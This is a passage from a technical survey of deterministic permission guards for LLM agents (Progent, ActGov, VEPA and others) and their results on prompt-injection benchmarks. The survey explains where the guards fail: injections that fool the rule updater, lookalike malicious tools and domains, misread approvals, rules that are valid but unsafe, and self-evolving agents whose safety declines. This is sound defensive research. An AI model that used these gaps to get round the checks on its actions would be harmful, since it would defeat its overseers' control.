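### How a rule decides

Each rule has five parts: whether it allows or forbids a call, which tool it applies to, conditions on the arguments, a priority, and a response for blocked calls. The conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list, match a text pattern, or combine several tests with "and", "or" and "not".

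Suppose an office agent has two rules for sending email:

- Allow the call if the recipient has a company address.
- Forbid the call if the recipient is the all-staff mailing list.

When the agent tries to send an email, Progent sorts the rules for the email tool by priority and applies the first one whose conditions hold. If two rules have the same priority, the forbidding rule comes first, so the agent can write to colleagues but not to the whole staff. If the allowing rule had a higher priority, the agent could write to the whole staff as well. If no rule applies, Progent blocks the call. With this *default denial*, a missing permission usually makes the agent less useful but not less safe, though a missing prohibition can still cause harm if another rule allows the call.

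When Progent blocks a call, by default it returns an explanation and prompts the agent to try something else. It can also stop the agent or let the user decide what to do. Unlike a post-posed shield, it never substitutes another action, so blocking a call doesn't expand the agent's allowed set.

The check involves no language model, and the same call under the same rules always gets the same answer. But it can still enforce a badly written rule. Shi and colleagues provide two tools for people who write rules by hand. One detects conditions that don't fit an argument's type, such as a test for the third item of something that isn't a list. The other uses the SMT solver Z3 to find pairs of rules that could apply to the same call, and warns the writer in case the overlap is unintentional.

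### Comparing the old policy with the new one

Let P(c) mean that the current policy P allows the call c, and let P′ be the proposed policy. The solver looks for a call that satisfies:

P′(c) ∧ ¬P(c)

If the solver finds a call that the new policy P′ allows but the old policy P does not, the change is an expansion. If it proves that no such call exists, the change is a narrowing.

The solver compares the calls that the policies allow, however the updater has worded the rules. These invented examples show why this matters:

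| Proposed change | Newly allowed call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the payment limit from 100 to 50 euros | None | Narrowing |
| Replace "alice" with "bob" as the only Slack recipient | A message to "bob" | Expansion |
| Delete the rule that forbids emails to all staff | An email to all staff | Expansion |
| Drop the @ sign from the pattern for company addresses | An email to an outsider whose domain name ends with the company's | Expansion |

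The second change leaves the number of permitted recipients the same, but it needs approval because one of them is new. The third removes a restraint, as a deletion did in Garrone's experiment. A program that only counted rules would treat it as a reduction in permissions.

Gordon worked out in advance which types of edit can only remove options. Progent instead checks each edit individually, so the updater can rewrite the whole policy. Because the solver analyzes one call at a time, it avoids the search through combinations of states that limits Gordon's method to small teams, but it also can't detect harm from a combination of permitted calls. A later section covers this problem.

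### Monotonic confinement

Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee *monotonic confinement*: without approval, the agent's allowed set can shrink or stay the same, but it can't grow. Let Aᵢ be the set of calls that the policy allows at step i. If nobody approves an expansion between step i and a later step j, then:

Aⱼ ⊆ Aᵢ

The proof goes through the steps one by one. After each step, there are three possibilities:

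- The updater proposes no change, and the allowed set stays the same.
- It proposes a narrowing. The solver has proved that the new set lies within the old one.
- It proposes an expansion, which by assumption doesn't get approval. The old policy remains in force.

In each case Aₖ₊₁ ⊆ Aₖ, and linking these relations from step i to step j gives Aⱼ ⊆ Aᵢ. Progent also blocks every call outside the current set, so any call the agent carries out at step j was already allowed at step i.

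The proof does not depend on how the language models behave, so the guarantee would hold even if an attacker controlled everything the agent and the updater wrote. It does require that the solver and the program that checks calls both work correctly and interpret the rules in the same way.

Every tool call must also pass through Progent. Developers can cover all of an agent's tools by wrapping them in Progent with a few lines of code. Users of a finished product can instead run Progent as a *proxy* between the agent and its external tools. This requires no changes to the agent, but calls to tools built into the product bypass the policy, just as the office agent's web links bypassed the verified mail program.

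The guarantee keeps the agent within permissions that somebody has already accepted, but it doesn't show that those permissions are safe. If the first policy lets the agent pay any amount to anyone, an attacker can empty the account without any expansion of the policy. The updater writes the first policy without reading outside material, but it can still misinterpret the user's request, or the request may be vague.

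An agent can cause harm even while following a sensible policy. If it has permission to book a hotel, it may book the one that a planted review recommends. Shi and colleagues excluded two attacks of this type from their tests because, they argued, even a person couldn't tell that the information was false. Progent also doesn't check the agent's written answers, so an injection could make the agent give its user false information. If the approver accepts a malicious expansion, the guarantee then applies to the new, larger set of permissions.

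An attacker could also exploit updates that narrow permissions. If an injection leads the updater to remove the agent's access to the calendar, the solver correctly finds that the change allows nothing new, and Progent applies it at once. The agent may then be unable to finish its task.

### Results on two benchmarks

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks. *AgentDojo* simulates personal assistants that handle banking, Slack messages, travel, and emails and calendars, and it hides instructions in the data that the tools return. The tasks in *ASB* (Agent Security Bench) take one step and involve about three tools, but the attacker can also give the agent a malicious tool. The attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, and utility is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes.

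On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without a defence, compared with 1.0% when the agent used Progent. On ASB, the rate was 70.3% without a defence and 3.9% with Progent. Utility stayed about the same on both. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could have recognised them without knowing which tools to trust. When they wrote rules by hand using that knowledge, attack success fell to zero.

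Progent's conditions on tool arguments seem to explain part of the improvement. An older defence uses a language model to select the necessary tools at the start and removes the rest. It doesn't restrict arguments, so it must either allow payments to any recipient or remove the payment tool entirely. On AgentDojo, this defence stopped fewer attacks than Progent and reduced utility more.

In the runs that produced these headline figures, Progent approved every expansion automatically, so every update took effect whatever the solver found. The figures therefore don't measure monotonic confinement, which restricts only unapproved expansions. The 1.0% mainly shows how well a language model writes permission rules when nobody checks them. Shi and colleagues chose automatic approval as a worst case, to represent a user who accepts every request.

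They also compared four ways of handling updates on AgentDojo:

| Setting | What happens to updates | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Disable Update | The first policy stays in force throughout | Higher than with Auto-Approve |
| Auto-Deny | Progent applies narrowings and refuses all expansions | Slightly lower than with Auto-Approve |
| Auto-Approve | Progent applies all updates | 1.0% |
| Manual Approval | A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

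The first policy provides most of the protection. In Shi and colleagues' tests of the original version, it reduced attack success from 41.2% to 3.8% without any updates. Many AgentDojo requests state clearly what the user wants, so the updater can set suitable limits before the agent reads anything. Updates improved protection further even when Progent approved all of them, probably because most removed permissions and only 6% expanded them. Auto-Approve also completed more tasks than Disable Update, since some tasks require permissions that the first policy lacks.

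The guarantee limits the agent most under Auto-Deny, where the agent can never make a call that the first policy didn't allow. Any attack that succeeded in this setting must therefore have used permissions the agent had from the start.

The 0% under Manual Approval depends on an unusually careful reviewer. Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewer never gives the agent unrestricted access to highly sensitive tools, such as the one that sends money, and always rejects malicious recipients. Yin (2026), in *The Same Zero*, argues more generally that a measured attack rate of zero is not a guarantee, because two defences can both score zero for very different reasons. Yin therefore rates the two parts of Progent separately. The quality of the permission rules depends on whoever designs them, while a theorem supports the limit on expanding permissions without approval.

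If each task involves ten updates, a 6% rate means about three approval requests for every five tasks. That sounds manageable, although a later section covers how people handle such requests in practice. The rate could be much higher for other work, because AgentDojo rarely requires an agent to change its plans.

### Open-ended tasks

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to plan as it goes. For most of the others, such as paying a bill stored in a file, the agent can predict every tool it will need. A defence can therefore score well by holding the agent to its original plan. AgentDojo also contains few helpful instructions from third parties, such as a message on a checkout page asking the customer to log in first, so a defence loses little by ignoring all of them.

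AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, and every one requires new planning along the way and includes helpful instructions of this kind. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average and offer 33 tools, compared with 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo. Progent still stopped almost all attacks, but the agents completed far fewer tasks:

| Agent's language model | Utility without defence | Utility with Progent | Attack success without defence | Attack success with Progent |
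|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% | 37.8% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 25.0% | 20.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.0% | 13.3% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 3.3% | 11.9% | 0.5% |

Li and colleagues explain that the language model has trouble choosing the right permissions from a large set of tools. Its mistakes accumulate over a long task until Progent blocks almost every useful tool, which makes a low attack rate much less impressive.

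Security doesn't explain the whole loss. The defence DRIFT also starts from a plan, but it uses a language model to judge whether departures from the plan are acceptable. With GPT-4o, it completed 30.0% of tasks and let through only 0.8% of attacks. But DRIFT has no equivalent of monotonic confinement, so its result depends on the language model's judgement.

Li and colleagues cite Progent under its original title, so they probably tested the version without the solver check. The revised version could make this problem worse. If the updater removes a permission by mistake, the removal takes effect at once, but restoring it counts as an expansion and needs approval. Under Auto-Deny, the agent could never get the permission back. The agent's permissions therefore tend to shrink over a long task unless the approver keeps correcting the updater's mistakes.

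### How old the models are

Most of Shi and colleagues' experiments used GPT-4o from August 2024 as both the agent and the updater. Newer models resist AgentDojo's attacks better on their own. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, followed 6.8% of the injections without a defence and 0.5% with Progent. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) reported in *AutoDojo* that Claude Haiku 4.5 followed only 0.3% of AgentDojo's standard injections without a defence. Such models follow too few injections for any defence to match the headline drop of almost 39 percentage points.

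Newer models may still need protection. Li and colleagues suspect that developers have trained many of them on widely used attack texts, including the one that comes with AgentDojo. Attackers can write new ones. When Ma and colleagues used attacks that adapt to the defence, 52.4% succeeded against an unprotected GPT-4o-mini agent and 7.7% against one with Progent. Progent reduced utility by up to 7 percentage points across the models they tested.

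Shi and colleagues also tried attacks aimed at the updater, with every expansion approved automatically. The attack success rate rose only slightly. The updater usually ignored the injected requests, but the theorem doesn't require it to.

### Should a language model write the updates?

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, criticise Progent for relying on a language model to change permissions. They discuss the original version, which updates permissions in two stages. The model first sees the tool call without its result and decides whether an update might be necessary. If so, it sees the result and writes the new policy. An injection in the result can't influence the first decision. But reading an email is an obvious reason to consider an update, so the model will often reach the second stage, where it has to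 recognise and ignore any malicious instructions.

Villa and colleagues recommend that a separate model, isolated from the agent, evaluate each proposed update. In their framework, a "creative" system proposes answers and a "boring" one accepts or rejects them. They prove that if the creative system reliably meets one requirement under attack, and the boring system reliably judges another, the combination meets both. For example, the creative system could make sure answers are useful while the boring one rejects harmful ones. The theorem assumes both systems are secure and doesn't cover how to build them.

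The solver check that Shi and colleagues have since added does part of this job. It is separate from the agent, and no text can make it classify an expansion as a narrowing, so the updater can no longer widen the policy on its own. But the solver doesn't check whether an expansion is appropriate. It would classify both permission to post a summary on Slack and permission to forward the inbox to an outsider as expansions.

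The approval setting determines how much of the criticism still applies. Auto-Deny blocks all expansions, so the criticism no longer applies to them, but tasks that need more permissions fail. With Auto-Approve, the criticism applies in full, because an injection that fools the updater changes the policy just as it could in the original version. Under Manual Approval, protection depends on whether the reviewer rejects expansions caused by an injection.

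A second language model could take the reviewer's place, as Villa and colleagues suggest. But in the to-do list example, the user's request doesn't mention Slack, so a model that sees only the request and the proposed rules can't tell whether the agent needs Slack. It would have to read the email as well, and because an attacker may have written that text, an injection could fool the second model too.

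## ActGov and VEPA: rules rewritten by a language model and checked before use

Progent's solver can't determine whether an expansion is appropriate. Engineers can go further by stating in advance what every version of the rules must guarantee. A language model can then write and revise the rules, while a deterministic checker rejects any version that breaks the guarantee.

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) does this for rules written as Python code. Suppose an administrator asks that the office agent never email anyone outside the company. A language model writes a function that allows or denies each action, together with conditions on its inputs and outputs. One condition might be that the function allows an email only if every recipient on its input list has a company address. The model then looks for ambiguities in the request, and a program tests the code. The verifier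 Nagini then tries to prove that the output conditions hold whenever the input conditions do. If the proof fails, the model revises the code. Once the function is in use, a language model reads the agent's inputs and outputs to fill in the list of recipients. If the model misses a recipient, the function may allow an email to an outsider even though the proof is correct.

VeriGuard stopped every attack in the ASB benchmark, but the proof probably contributed little to that result. When Miculicich and colleagues added the components one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added the proof. The proof may still help against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain. A person also has to check that the conditions match what the administrator meant, because a language model wrote those too.

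ActGov and VEPA, both from autumn 2026, have a language model revise a whole set of rules in response to failures. ActGov finishes its revisions before deployment, but VEPA keeps revising its rules while the agent works.

### ActGov: a form with a fixed set of answers

A solver can't search every text that an agent might read. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, therefore reduce each proposed tool call and its context to a set of *records*, each with a finite list of possible values. It is like filling in a form that has only tick boxes. There are three levels of record:

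- Deterministic records come directly from structured data, such as whether a tool sends information out or deletes something.
- Semantic records mostly require a language model to read text and choose a value. For example, it classifies the source of a recipient's address as the user's request, a trusted document, the context of the task, injected content, the agent's own invention or unknown.
- Composed records combine other records by fixed logic, such as whether a download link comes from a page that belongs to the task.

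The catalogue lists about 60 kinds of record. A language model fills in only four of them directly, but these include the source and role of every argument, and many of the rules depend on that information.

The rules also come in three layers. *Task permissions*, which ActGov derives from the user's request, give the agent the minimum tools and resources for that request. *Hard invariants* apply to every task. One of them forbids sending anything to a target that comes from injected content. *Procedural obligations* require the agent to get approval or meet some other condition before it acts in doubtful cases. A call goes ahead only if the task permissions include it and no other rule blocks it.

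Suppose a user asks the agent to email a report to the company's accountant. With the rules for AgentDyn, the decision would depend mainly on the source of the address:

| Source of the address | Decision |
|---|---|
| The user's request | Allow |
| A contact list that the agent read for this task | Allow if the link to the task is clear, otherwise escalate |
| A hidden instruction on a web page | Deny |
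| The agent's own guess | Ask for approval |

The agent may therefore gain allowed actions during a task even though its rules never change. The same rule that blocks the email when the address has no valid source permits it once the agent has read the contact list. Progent would need a new rule to permit the email unless its first policy already allowed the recipient.

### Searching for a permitted violation

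A language model prepares the rules by studying tool descriptions, successful runs of harmless tasks, and attacks that got through. The harmless tasks reveal rules that are too strict, and the attacks reveal missing ones. Zhang and colleagues instruct the model to use attacks only to justify restricting the agent, never to give it a new permission.

The solver Z3 then checks each new version against a list of security assertions. For every assertion, it searches for a set of records r and a decision v that satisfy:

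Domain(r) ∧ Rules(r, v) ∧ ¬Assertion(r, v)

Domain(r) means every record has one of its permitted values, and Rules(r, v) means the rules give r the decision v. A solution is therefore a case where the rules permit something the assertion forbids.

A toy version needs three records: whether the action sends something out, whether the task calls for sending, and which of the six sources the recipient came from. These give 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 combinations. Suppose the only rule denies sending when the task doesn't call for it, while the assertion forbids sending to any recipient from injected content. Z3 finds a violation in which the task calls for sending, the recipient comes from injected content, and the rules allow the call. This would happen if the user asked for a report to go to the accountant and a hidden instruction supplied a different address. The language model can then add a rule that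 denies sending to recipients from injected content. With that rule added, Z3 finds no violations among the 24 combinations.

Unlike Progent, ActGov compares the rules with fixed assertions, so a revision can allow more than the previous version and still pass. Once none of the searches finds anything, an administrator reviews the rules and ActGov freezes them, so no solver has to run while the agent is working.

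### ActGov's results

For the main tests, GPT-5.5 proposed the rules over ten rounds, with human review. Zhang and colleagues divided each benchmark's attacks into two halves, one for developing the rules and the other for testing them. These are the results on AgentDyn, the benchmark of open-ended tasks on which Progent had blocked most useful work:

| Agent's language model | Tasks completed without defence | With ActGov | With Progent | Attack success without defence | With ActGov | With Progent |
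|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-flash | 66.7% | 66.7% | 15.0% | 4.6% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 65.0% | 61.7% | 20.0% | 3.6% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 76.7% | 60.0% | 21.7% | 8.6% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.7% | 43.3% | 3.3% | 11.1% | 0.7% | 1.8% |

The completion figures are for runs without an attack. With 280 attacks in the test half, 0.4% is one successful attack and 0.7% is two. ActGov's advantage over Progent is therefore mainly that the agent gets more work done.

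On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against ActGov, but the share of tasks the agents completed fell by 4 to 14 percentage points. Without a defence, only 3% to 7% of attacks succeeded, so whether ActGov is worth using depends on how much damage one successful attack can do. With Progent, at most 0.8% of attacks succeeded. The DeepSeek agent completed more tasks with Progent than with ActGov (81.6% against 75.5%), but agents using the other three models completed fewer.

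The comparison on AgentDyn gives ActGov an advantage, because its rules came from half of the benchmark's attacks and a human reviewer, while Progent writes a new policy from each request. Every completion score is a multiple of 1/60, which suggests that the test used all 60 of the benchmark's user tasks. If so, the model that wrote ActGov's rules had probably seen many of the same tasks during development, paired with different attacks.

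Two further experiments support this concern. When DeepSeek wrote the rules in five rounds without human review, the agent completed 53.3% of AgentDyn's tasks instead of 60.0%. When Qwen or MiniMax wrote them, it completed only about 30%. Rules developed on AgentDojo did much worse on AgentDyn, where the agent completed 10.0% of tasks. With rules developed on AgentDyn, it completed 22.4% of AgentDojo's tasks. No attack succeeded in either of these transfer tests, because the rules blocked almost everything unfamiliar.

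The rules transfer badly partly because some are specific to the benchmarks' tasks. One blocks an agent from reading a bank balance before paying a bill unless the task requires it, and another blocks it from overwriting a GitHub repository by force. These precautions are sensible for those tasks, but a company with other tools would need other rules. ActGov also stops adapting its rules at deployment, so a new kind of task requires another round of development and proof.

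### VEPA: rules that learn from feedback

VEPA keeps changing its rules after deployment. Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, start with no rules at all and add them as people report which of the guard's decisions were right or wrong. A language model first converts each agent action into a *typed event*, a record with fixed fields and a finite list of values for each. Here is a simplified event for an email from the office agent to the outside accountant:

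| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Actor | Office agent |
| Action | Send email |
| Data | Confidential |
| Recipient | External |
| Purpose | Audit |
| Authorization | Approved by a manager |
| Context | No injected instructions |
| Tool | Mail program |

Some of these values can come directly from the log of tool calls. The language model has to read the text to determine the others, and it enters "unknown" if the text is inconclusive.

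A rule lists the permitted values for some of the fields and gives a decision. Suppose VEPA has two rules:

- Refuse if the data is confidential and the recipient is external.
- Allow if a manager has approved the action.

The email above matches both rules, so they *conflict*. The checker finds this before any such email arrives. For each field, it looks for a value that both rules accept. If every field has one, some possible event matches both rules, and the checker rejects the policy if the rules' decisions differ. It also returns that event as an example so that the language model can repair the rules, for example by limiting the refusal to emails without a manager's approval.

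VEPA treats "unknown" like any other value, so a rule that allows sending when the recipient is *not* external also matches an unknown recipient. Such a rule would let the agent send a file to someone the guard has no information about, unless it explicitly excludes "unknown". Nguyen and colleagues tell the language model to add this exclusion, but a rule without it is still valid and may cause no conflict.

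### Trading repairs against regressions

A new rule can correct one mistake and cause another. VEPA defines a *regression* as an event that the old policy decided correctly but the changed policy gets wrong or no longer decides. After each round of feedback, the language model proposes up to 30 patches, which may add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules. The checker discards any patched policy that contains an invalid rule or a conflict. VEPA then replays past events through each remaining policy to see which failures it repairs and which correct decisions it breaks.

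The search keeps every policy that no other policy beats on both counts. To find new ones, it picks a policy from this group, with a preference for those that behave differently from the rest, and asks the language model to improve it. Suppose three candidates remain at the end:

| Candidate | Repair score | Regression score | Weaker of repair and (1 − regression) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
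| B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

VEPA drops C because B repairs more decisions and breaks fewer. It then compares A and B by their weaker scores and selects B. This comparison prevents a policy from being selected for its repairs alone, but it doesn't rule out regressions, since even B breaks some decisions that were correct before.

### How much evidence a rule needs

A rule that passes these checks may still fit only the few examples that prompted it. VEPA therefore keeps it inactive until enough feedback supports it. A label that agrees with the rule's decision counts as a confirmation, and one that disagrees counts as a contradiction. VEPA starts from a *uniform prior*, which treats every possible error rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The feedback then gives this distribution for the rule's true error rate:

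error rate ~ Beta(1 + contradictions, 1 + confirmations)

Suppose a company activates a rule only if the 95% quantile of this distribution is at most 0.15. This requires at least a 95% probability that the rule is wrong on no more than 15% of the events it covers.

| Confirmations | Contradictions | 95% quantile | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0 | 0.153 | Inactive |
| 18 | 0 | 0.146 | Active |
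| 20 | 0 | 0.133 | Active |
| 20 | 1 | 0.198 | Suspended |
| 28 | 1 | 0.149 | Active again |

After 20 confirmations, a single contradiction suspends the rule, and restoring it takes eight more confirmations. A test based on plain accuracy would be much less strict, because a rule with one confirmation and no contradictions has 100% accuracy.

In their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues used the median instead of the 95% quantile, with a limit of 0.05. The choice makes a large difference to how many confirmations a rule needs:

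| Requirement | With no contradictions | With one contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 95% quantile at most 0.15 | 18 | 28 |
| Median at most 0.05 (the experiments) | 13 | About 32 |
| 95% quantile at most 0.05 | 58 | 91 |

The median lets rules take effect sooner, but it leaves up to a 50% chance that a rule's true error rate exceeds 5%. A company can set stricter limits for rules that allow actions than for rules that block them.

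The counts are also biased in the rule's favor. The language model writes a rule to fit past events, and VEPA then counts those same events as confirmations, so a new rule may become active immediately. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem with their train by making the agent choose measurements before seeing their values. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the bias and suggest counting only events that were not used to write the rule, although rules would then take longer to become active. They also note that VEPA re-evaluates the evidence after every round, while the probability statement applies only to a single round.

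No threshold helps if the feedback is consistently wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that converted reviewers' comments on contracts into labels. Whenever the program didn't find a certain phrase, it recorded "no violation", even if the reviewer had described one. In VEPA, 13 such labels could be enough to activate a rule that allows the violation.

### VEPA's results

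Nguyen and colleagues replayed recorded agent actions from three benchmarks and revealed the correct answer for half of them after each round. They measured performance with the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over "allow" and "refuse" decisions. A perfect guard would score 1.

By the last round, VEPA's active rules covered about 80% of new events on ASSEBench-Safety, 89% on ASSEBench-Security and 88% on ATBench. On the events they covered, VEPA scored 0.81 on ASSEBench-Safety, 0.02 higher than the best alternative, and 0.76 on ATBench, 0.09 higher than the best alternative.

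Nguyen and colleagues also mixed the three benchmarks. The table compares VEPA with two adaptive guards that store their rules in ordinary language, AGrail and the system from *LiSA* (2026) by Kim, Miculicich and colleagues:

| Test on the mixed benchmarks | VEPA | LiSA | AGrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 10 rounds, with 10% of the feedback reversed | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
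| 20 rounds | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 30 rounds | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

VEPA also broke fewer correct decisions, with a regression rate of 3.8% against 8.5% for LiSA. When only 5% of events received feedback, it still scored 0.79, while the best alternative scored 0.74. Its lead after 30 rounds is less certain, because scores varied by 0.06 to 0.07 between runs.

If "allow" and "refuse" were about equally common, a score of 0.81 means that roughly one covered decision in five was wrong, whereas the activation test aims for error rates below 5%. The scores are cumulative, so weak early rounds lower them, but the gap still suggests that counting old events as confirmations makes the rules look better than they are.

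In a separate test, Nguyen and colleagues removed one part of VEPA at a time. Removing the checker lowered the final F1 score by 0.13. Replacing the search with one that kept only the latest candidate lowered it by 0.04, and activating every rule at once lowered it by 0.03. This test counted every event that the active rules didn't cover as a mistake, so the drops reflect both worse decisions and lower coverage.

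In normal use, another guard has to decide the events VEPA doesn't cover. Nguyen and colleagues used a language model for this, and the combination outperformed the other systems on the full set of events. But with coverage of 80%, the language model makes one decision in five, and VEPA's guarantees don't apply to those decisions.

### A valid rule can still be unsafe

ActGov's solver proves that named security properties, such as "never send anything to a recipient from injected content", hold for every combination of records. VEPA's checker instead proves that each rule uses valid fields and values and that no two rules give opposite answers for the same event, so it would pass a policy with a single rule that allows everything.

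VEPA's other mechanisms would probably stop that rule, because feedback would soon contradict it. But that protection is statistical, and it works only after someone has observed and reported unsafe actions. To be certain that the agent never sends confidential files to outsiders, a company would have to add a separate check for that requirement on every new policy. VEPA's finite fields would make such a check straightforward.

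ActGov has the opposite weakness, because its assertions cover only the dangers that somebody thought of before deployment. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based guard for tool calls, similarly notes that executable rules can still produce a wrong decision if an exception is missing or a fact is incomplete. VEPA can learn about an unforeseen danger from feedback, but if a new attack depends on something that no field records, an engineer must extend the form before VEPA can write a rule against it.

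The two systems also differ in how the agent gains freedom. In ActGov, an administrator reviews every permission before deployment, whereas in VEPA a rule that allows a new kind of action takes effect without anyone's approval once it has enough confirmations. VEPA can also expand the set of allowed actions by suspending a rule that refuses an action, because the decision then passes to the language model, which may allow it. VEPA therefore has no equivalent of Progent's monotonic confinement.

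### When the form is filled in wrongly

Both proofs apply only after the language model has converted the text into a form, so they don't catch errors in that conversion. Suppose an attacker registers a domain that looks like the company's, and the language model enters a recipient at that domain as internal. A rule against sending confidential files to outsiders then doesn't apply, even though the proof that the rules are consistent is still correct. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) describes the same dependence on an earlier step for monitors that use temporal logic, which can't check anything until a *labelling function* has determined which statements about the conversation are true.

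Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues report how often their language models fill in a field wrongly. On other tasks, the accuracy of language models varies widely. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026), a language model extracted answers from other models' replies with 95% to 99% accuracy. In *Plant Memory* (2026), gpt-oss-120b read 399 synthetic maintenance orders and correctly identified the type of failure in 55.4% of them, compared with 88.9% for fixed rules.

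Even a small error rate matters over a long job. If a model gets each field right 99% of the time and a rule depends on three fields, all three are right about 97% of the time. Over 20 actions, the chance that every field is right is about 55%, assuming the errors are independent. If the model gets each field right only 95% of the time, that chance drops to about 5%. Many of these errors wouldn't change the decision, but an attacker would look for the ones that do.

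Approvals are especially easy to misread. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) describes language models that guard actions such as refunds and file deletions. In some tests, a guard correctly released an item that had the necessary approval, then released a similar item without it. Some guards' outputs then listed both items as approved by a manager or the legal department. The same mistake in VEPA would put "approved" in the authorization field, and a rule that requires approval would let the action through.

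The safest solution is to fill in fields from trusted data wherever possible. For example, the approval field could come from the company's approval system instead of the conversation. *Plant Memory* takes a similar approach and uses the language model only where the fixed rules find nothing. In *NOMOS* (2026), the rules for tool calls use structured fields, so an attacker's written claim that the account holder had approved a payment didn't affect the rules' decisions. None of these attacks reached its goal, although in 4.9% of cases the agent paid a different recipient whom the account holder had paid before.

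But some legitimate permissions exist only in text. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports 22 runs in which a system that checks agents against fixed promises raised false alarms. In 15 of them, the user had named the recipient in ordinary language, but the system's list of authorized recipients didn't reflect this. Ignoring text makes an agent's guard harder to deceive, but the agent also loses permissions that its user meant to give it.

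The problem also affects the rules, since a language model may turn a written policy into a well-formed rule with the wrong meaning. Dantas and colleagues warn that a proof based on such a rule gives false assurance. A later section discusses this risk.

### Adaptive guards without a formal check

Some guards, such as LiSA, use no formal rules. LiSA turns reported mistakes into general advice in ordinary language and gives the relevant advice to a language model, which makes the decision. VEPA's evidence test comes from LiSA. Kim and colleagues found that the test matters most when feedback is unreliable. When 20% of the feedback was reversed, LiSA scored 0.917 with the test, 0.883 with a test based on plain accuracy, and 0.854 with no test. When the feedback was correct, removing the test hardly changed the average score. Much of VEPA's resistance to bad feedback may therefore come from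 the evidence test rather than the formal checker.

The formal rules also have the advantages that the same typed event always gets the same decision and that the checker can find a conflict before it affects anyone. LiSA also looks for areas where feedback conflicts, but it shows the competing advice to the language model and lets the model choose.

*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapts more of the guard. After each task, the system revises its safety instructions, memory, skills and permission rules, and it periodically retrains the model that judges individual actions. Over a sequence of 1,024 tasks, 14.0% ended in an unsafe outcome, compared with 28.4% when the same system stayed fixed. The share of completed tasks rose from 43.8% to 76.1%. On 300 new tasks, with no further updates, the unsafe share was 7.7%.

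These are large improvements in both safety and usefulness, and neither ActGov nor VEPA has shown anything comparable on the same tasks. But SafeCoEvo offers no proof that its next update won't remove an important restriction. That risk is real for systems that learn from their own experience. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents stored memories only of harmless tasks, yet attacks on them soon succeeded more often. None of the agents returned to its original level of safety, and in runs of more than 800 steps their safety kept declining.

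## Checking whole sequences of an agent's actions

Progent, ActGov and VEPA check one proposed action at a time, but some harm arises only from a combination of actions. Suppose a bank has an *information barrier* between its advisers, who know about unannounced mergers, and its traders, who could illegally profit from that knowledge. An office agent is allowed to read the advisers' files and to send messages to the traders. If it reads a merger file and then messages the traders, it could reveal the merger to them. Taking away either permission would prevent this, but it would also stop harmless work such as telling the traders about an office move.

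Attackers can exploit the same gap. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs in which a banking agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the first run, the agent pays a supplier whose account number appears in the transaction list. In the second, it pays an attacker whose number appears only in an email. The payment looks equally ordinary in both runs, so a guard has to check where the account number came from.

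### Policies on paths

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose a general form for rules that depend on history. An *execution path* is the list of steps an agent has taken so far, with the type, input and output of each. A policy is then a function:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

The function takes the agent's identity and registered details (A), its path so far (P), the action it proposes (s\*), and a record shared by all the organisation's agents (Σ). It returns the probability that the action would break the rule. The function must be deterministic so that an auditor can reproduce every decision.

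Two of the paper's example policies would cover the bank. The barrier rule returns 1 if the agent has read data from one side and now proposes an action that involves the other. When the agent sends something outside the organisation, the sensitivity rule divides the highest sensitivity level of any data the agent has read so far by the highest possible level.

| Proposed action | Barrier rule | Sensitivity rule | Possible outcome |
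|---|---|---|---|
| Message the traders about an office move | 0 | 0 | Allow |
| Read a merger file (sensitivity 4 out of 5) | 0 | 0 | Allow |
| Email an outside law firm | 0 | 0.8 | Pause for human approval |
| Message the traders about an office move | 1 | 0 | Block and end the task |

The first and last actions are identical, but the agent has read the merger file in between. Although the permission policy never changes, the set of actions it allows shrinks as the agent reads. The set can also grow, for example if a rule permits an action once the path contains an approval. The shared record matters when agents work together, because if an advisory agent asks a trading agent for help, neither agent's own path shows what the other has read.

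In this framework, ordinary access control is a special case that depends only on the agent and the type of action, so it has to treat both messages to the traders the same way. Progent could treat them differently, but only if its updater proposed removing the permission after the agent read the file. The paper also lists prompting as a special case in its abstract, but its formal part describes prompting as "not a case at all". The second description is better, because an instruction such as "never tell the traders about mergers" makes a violation less likely, but nothing evaluates the action or stops it.

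### Adding up the scores

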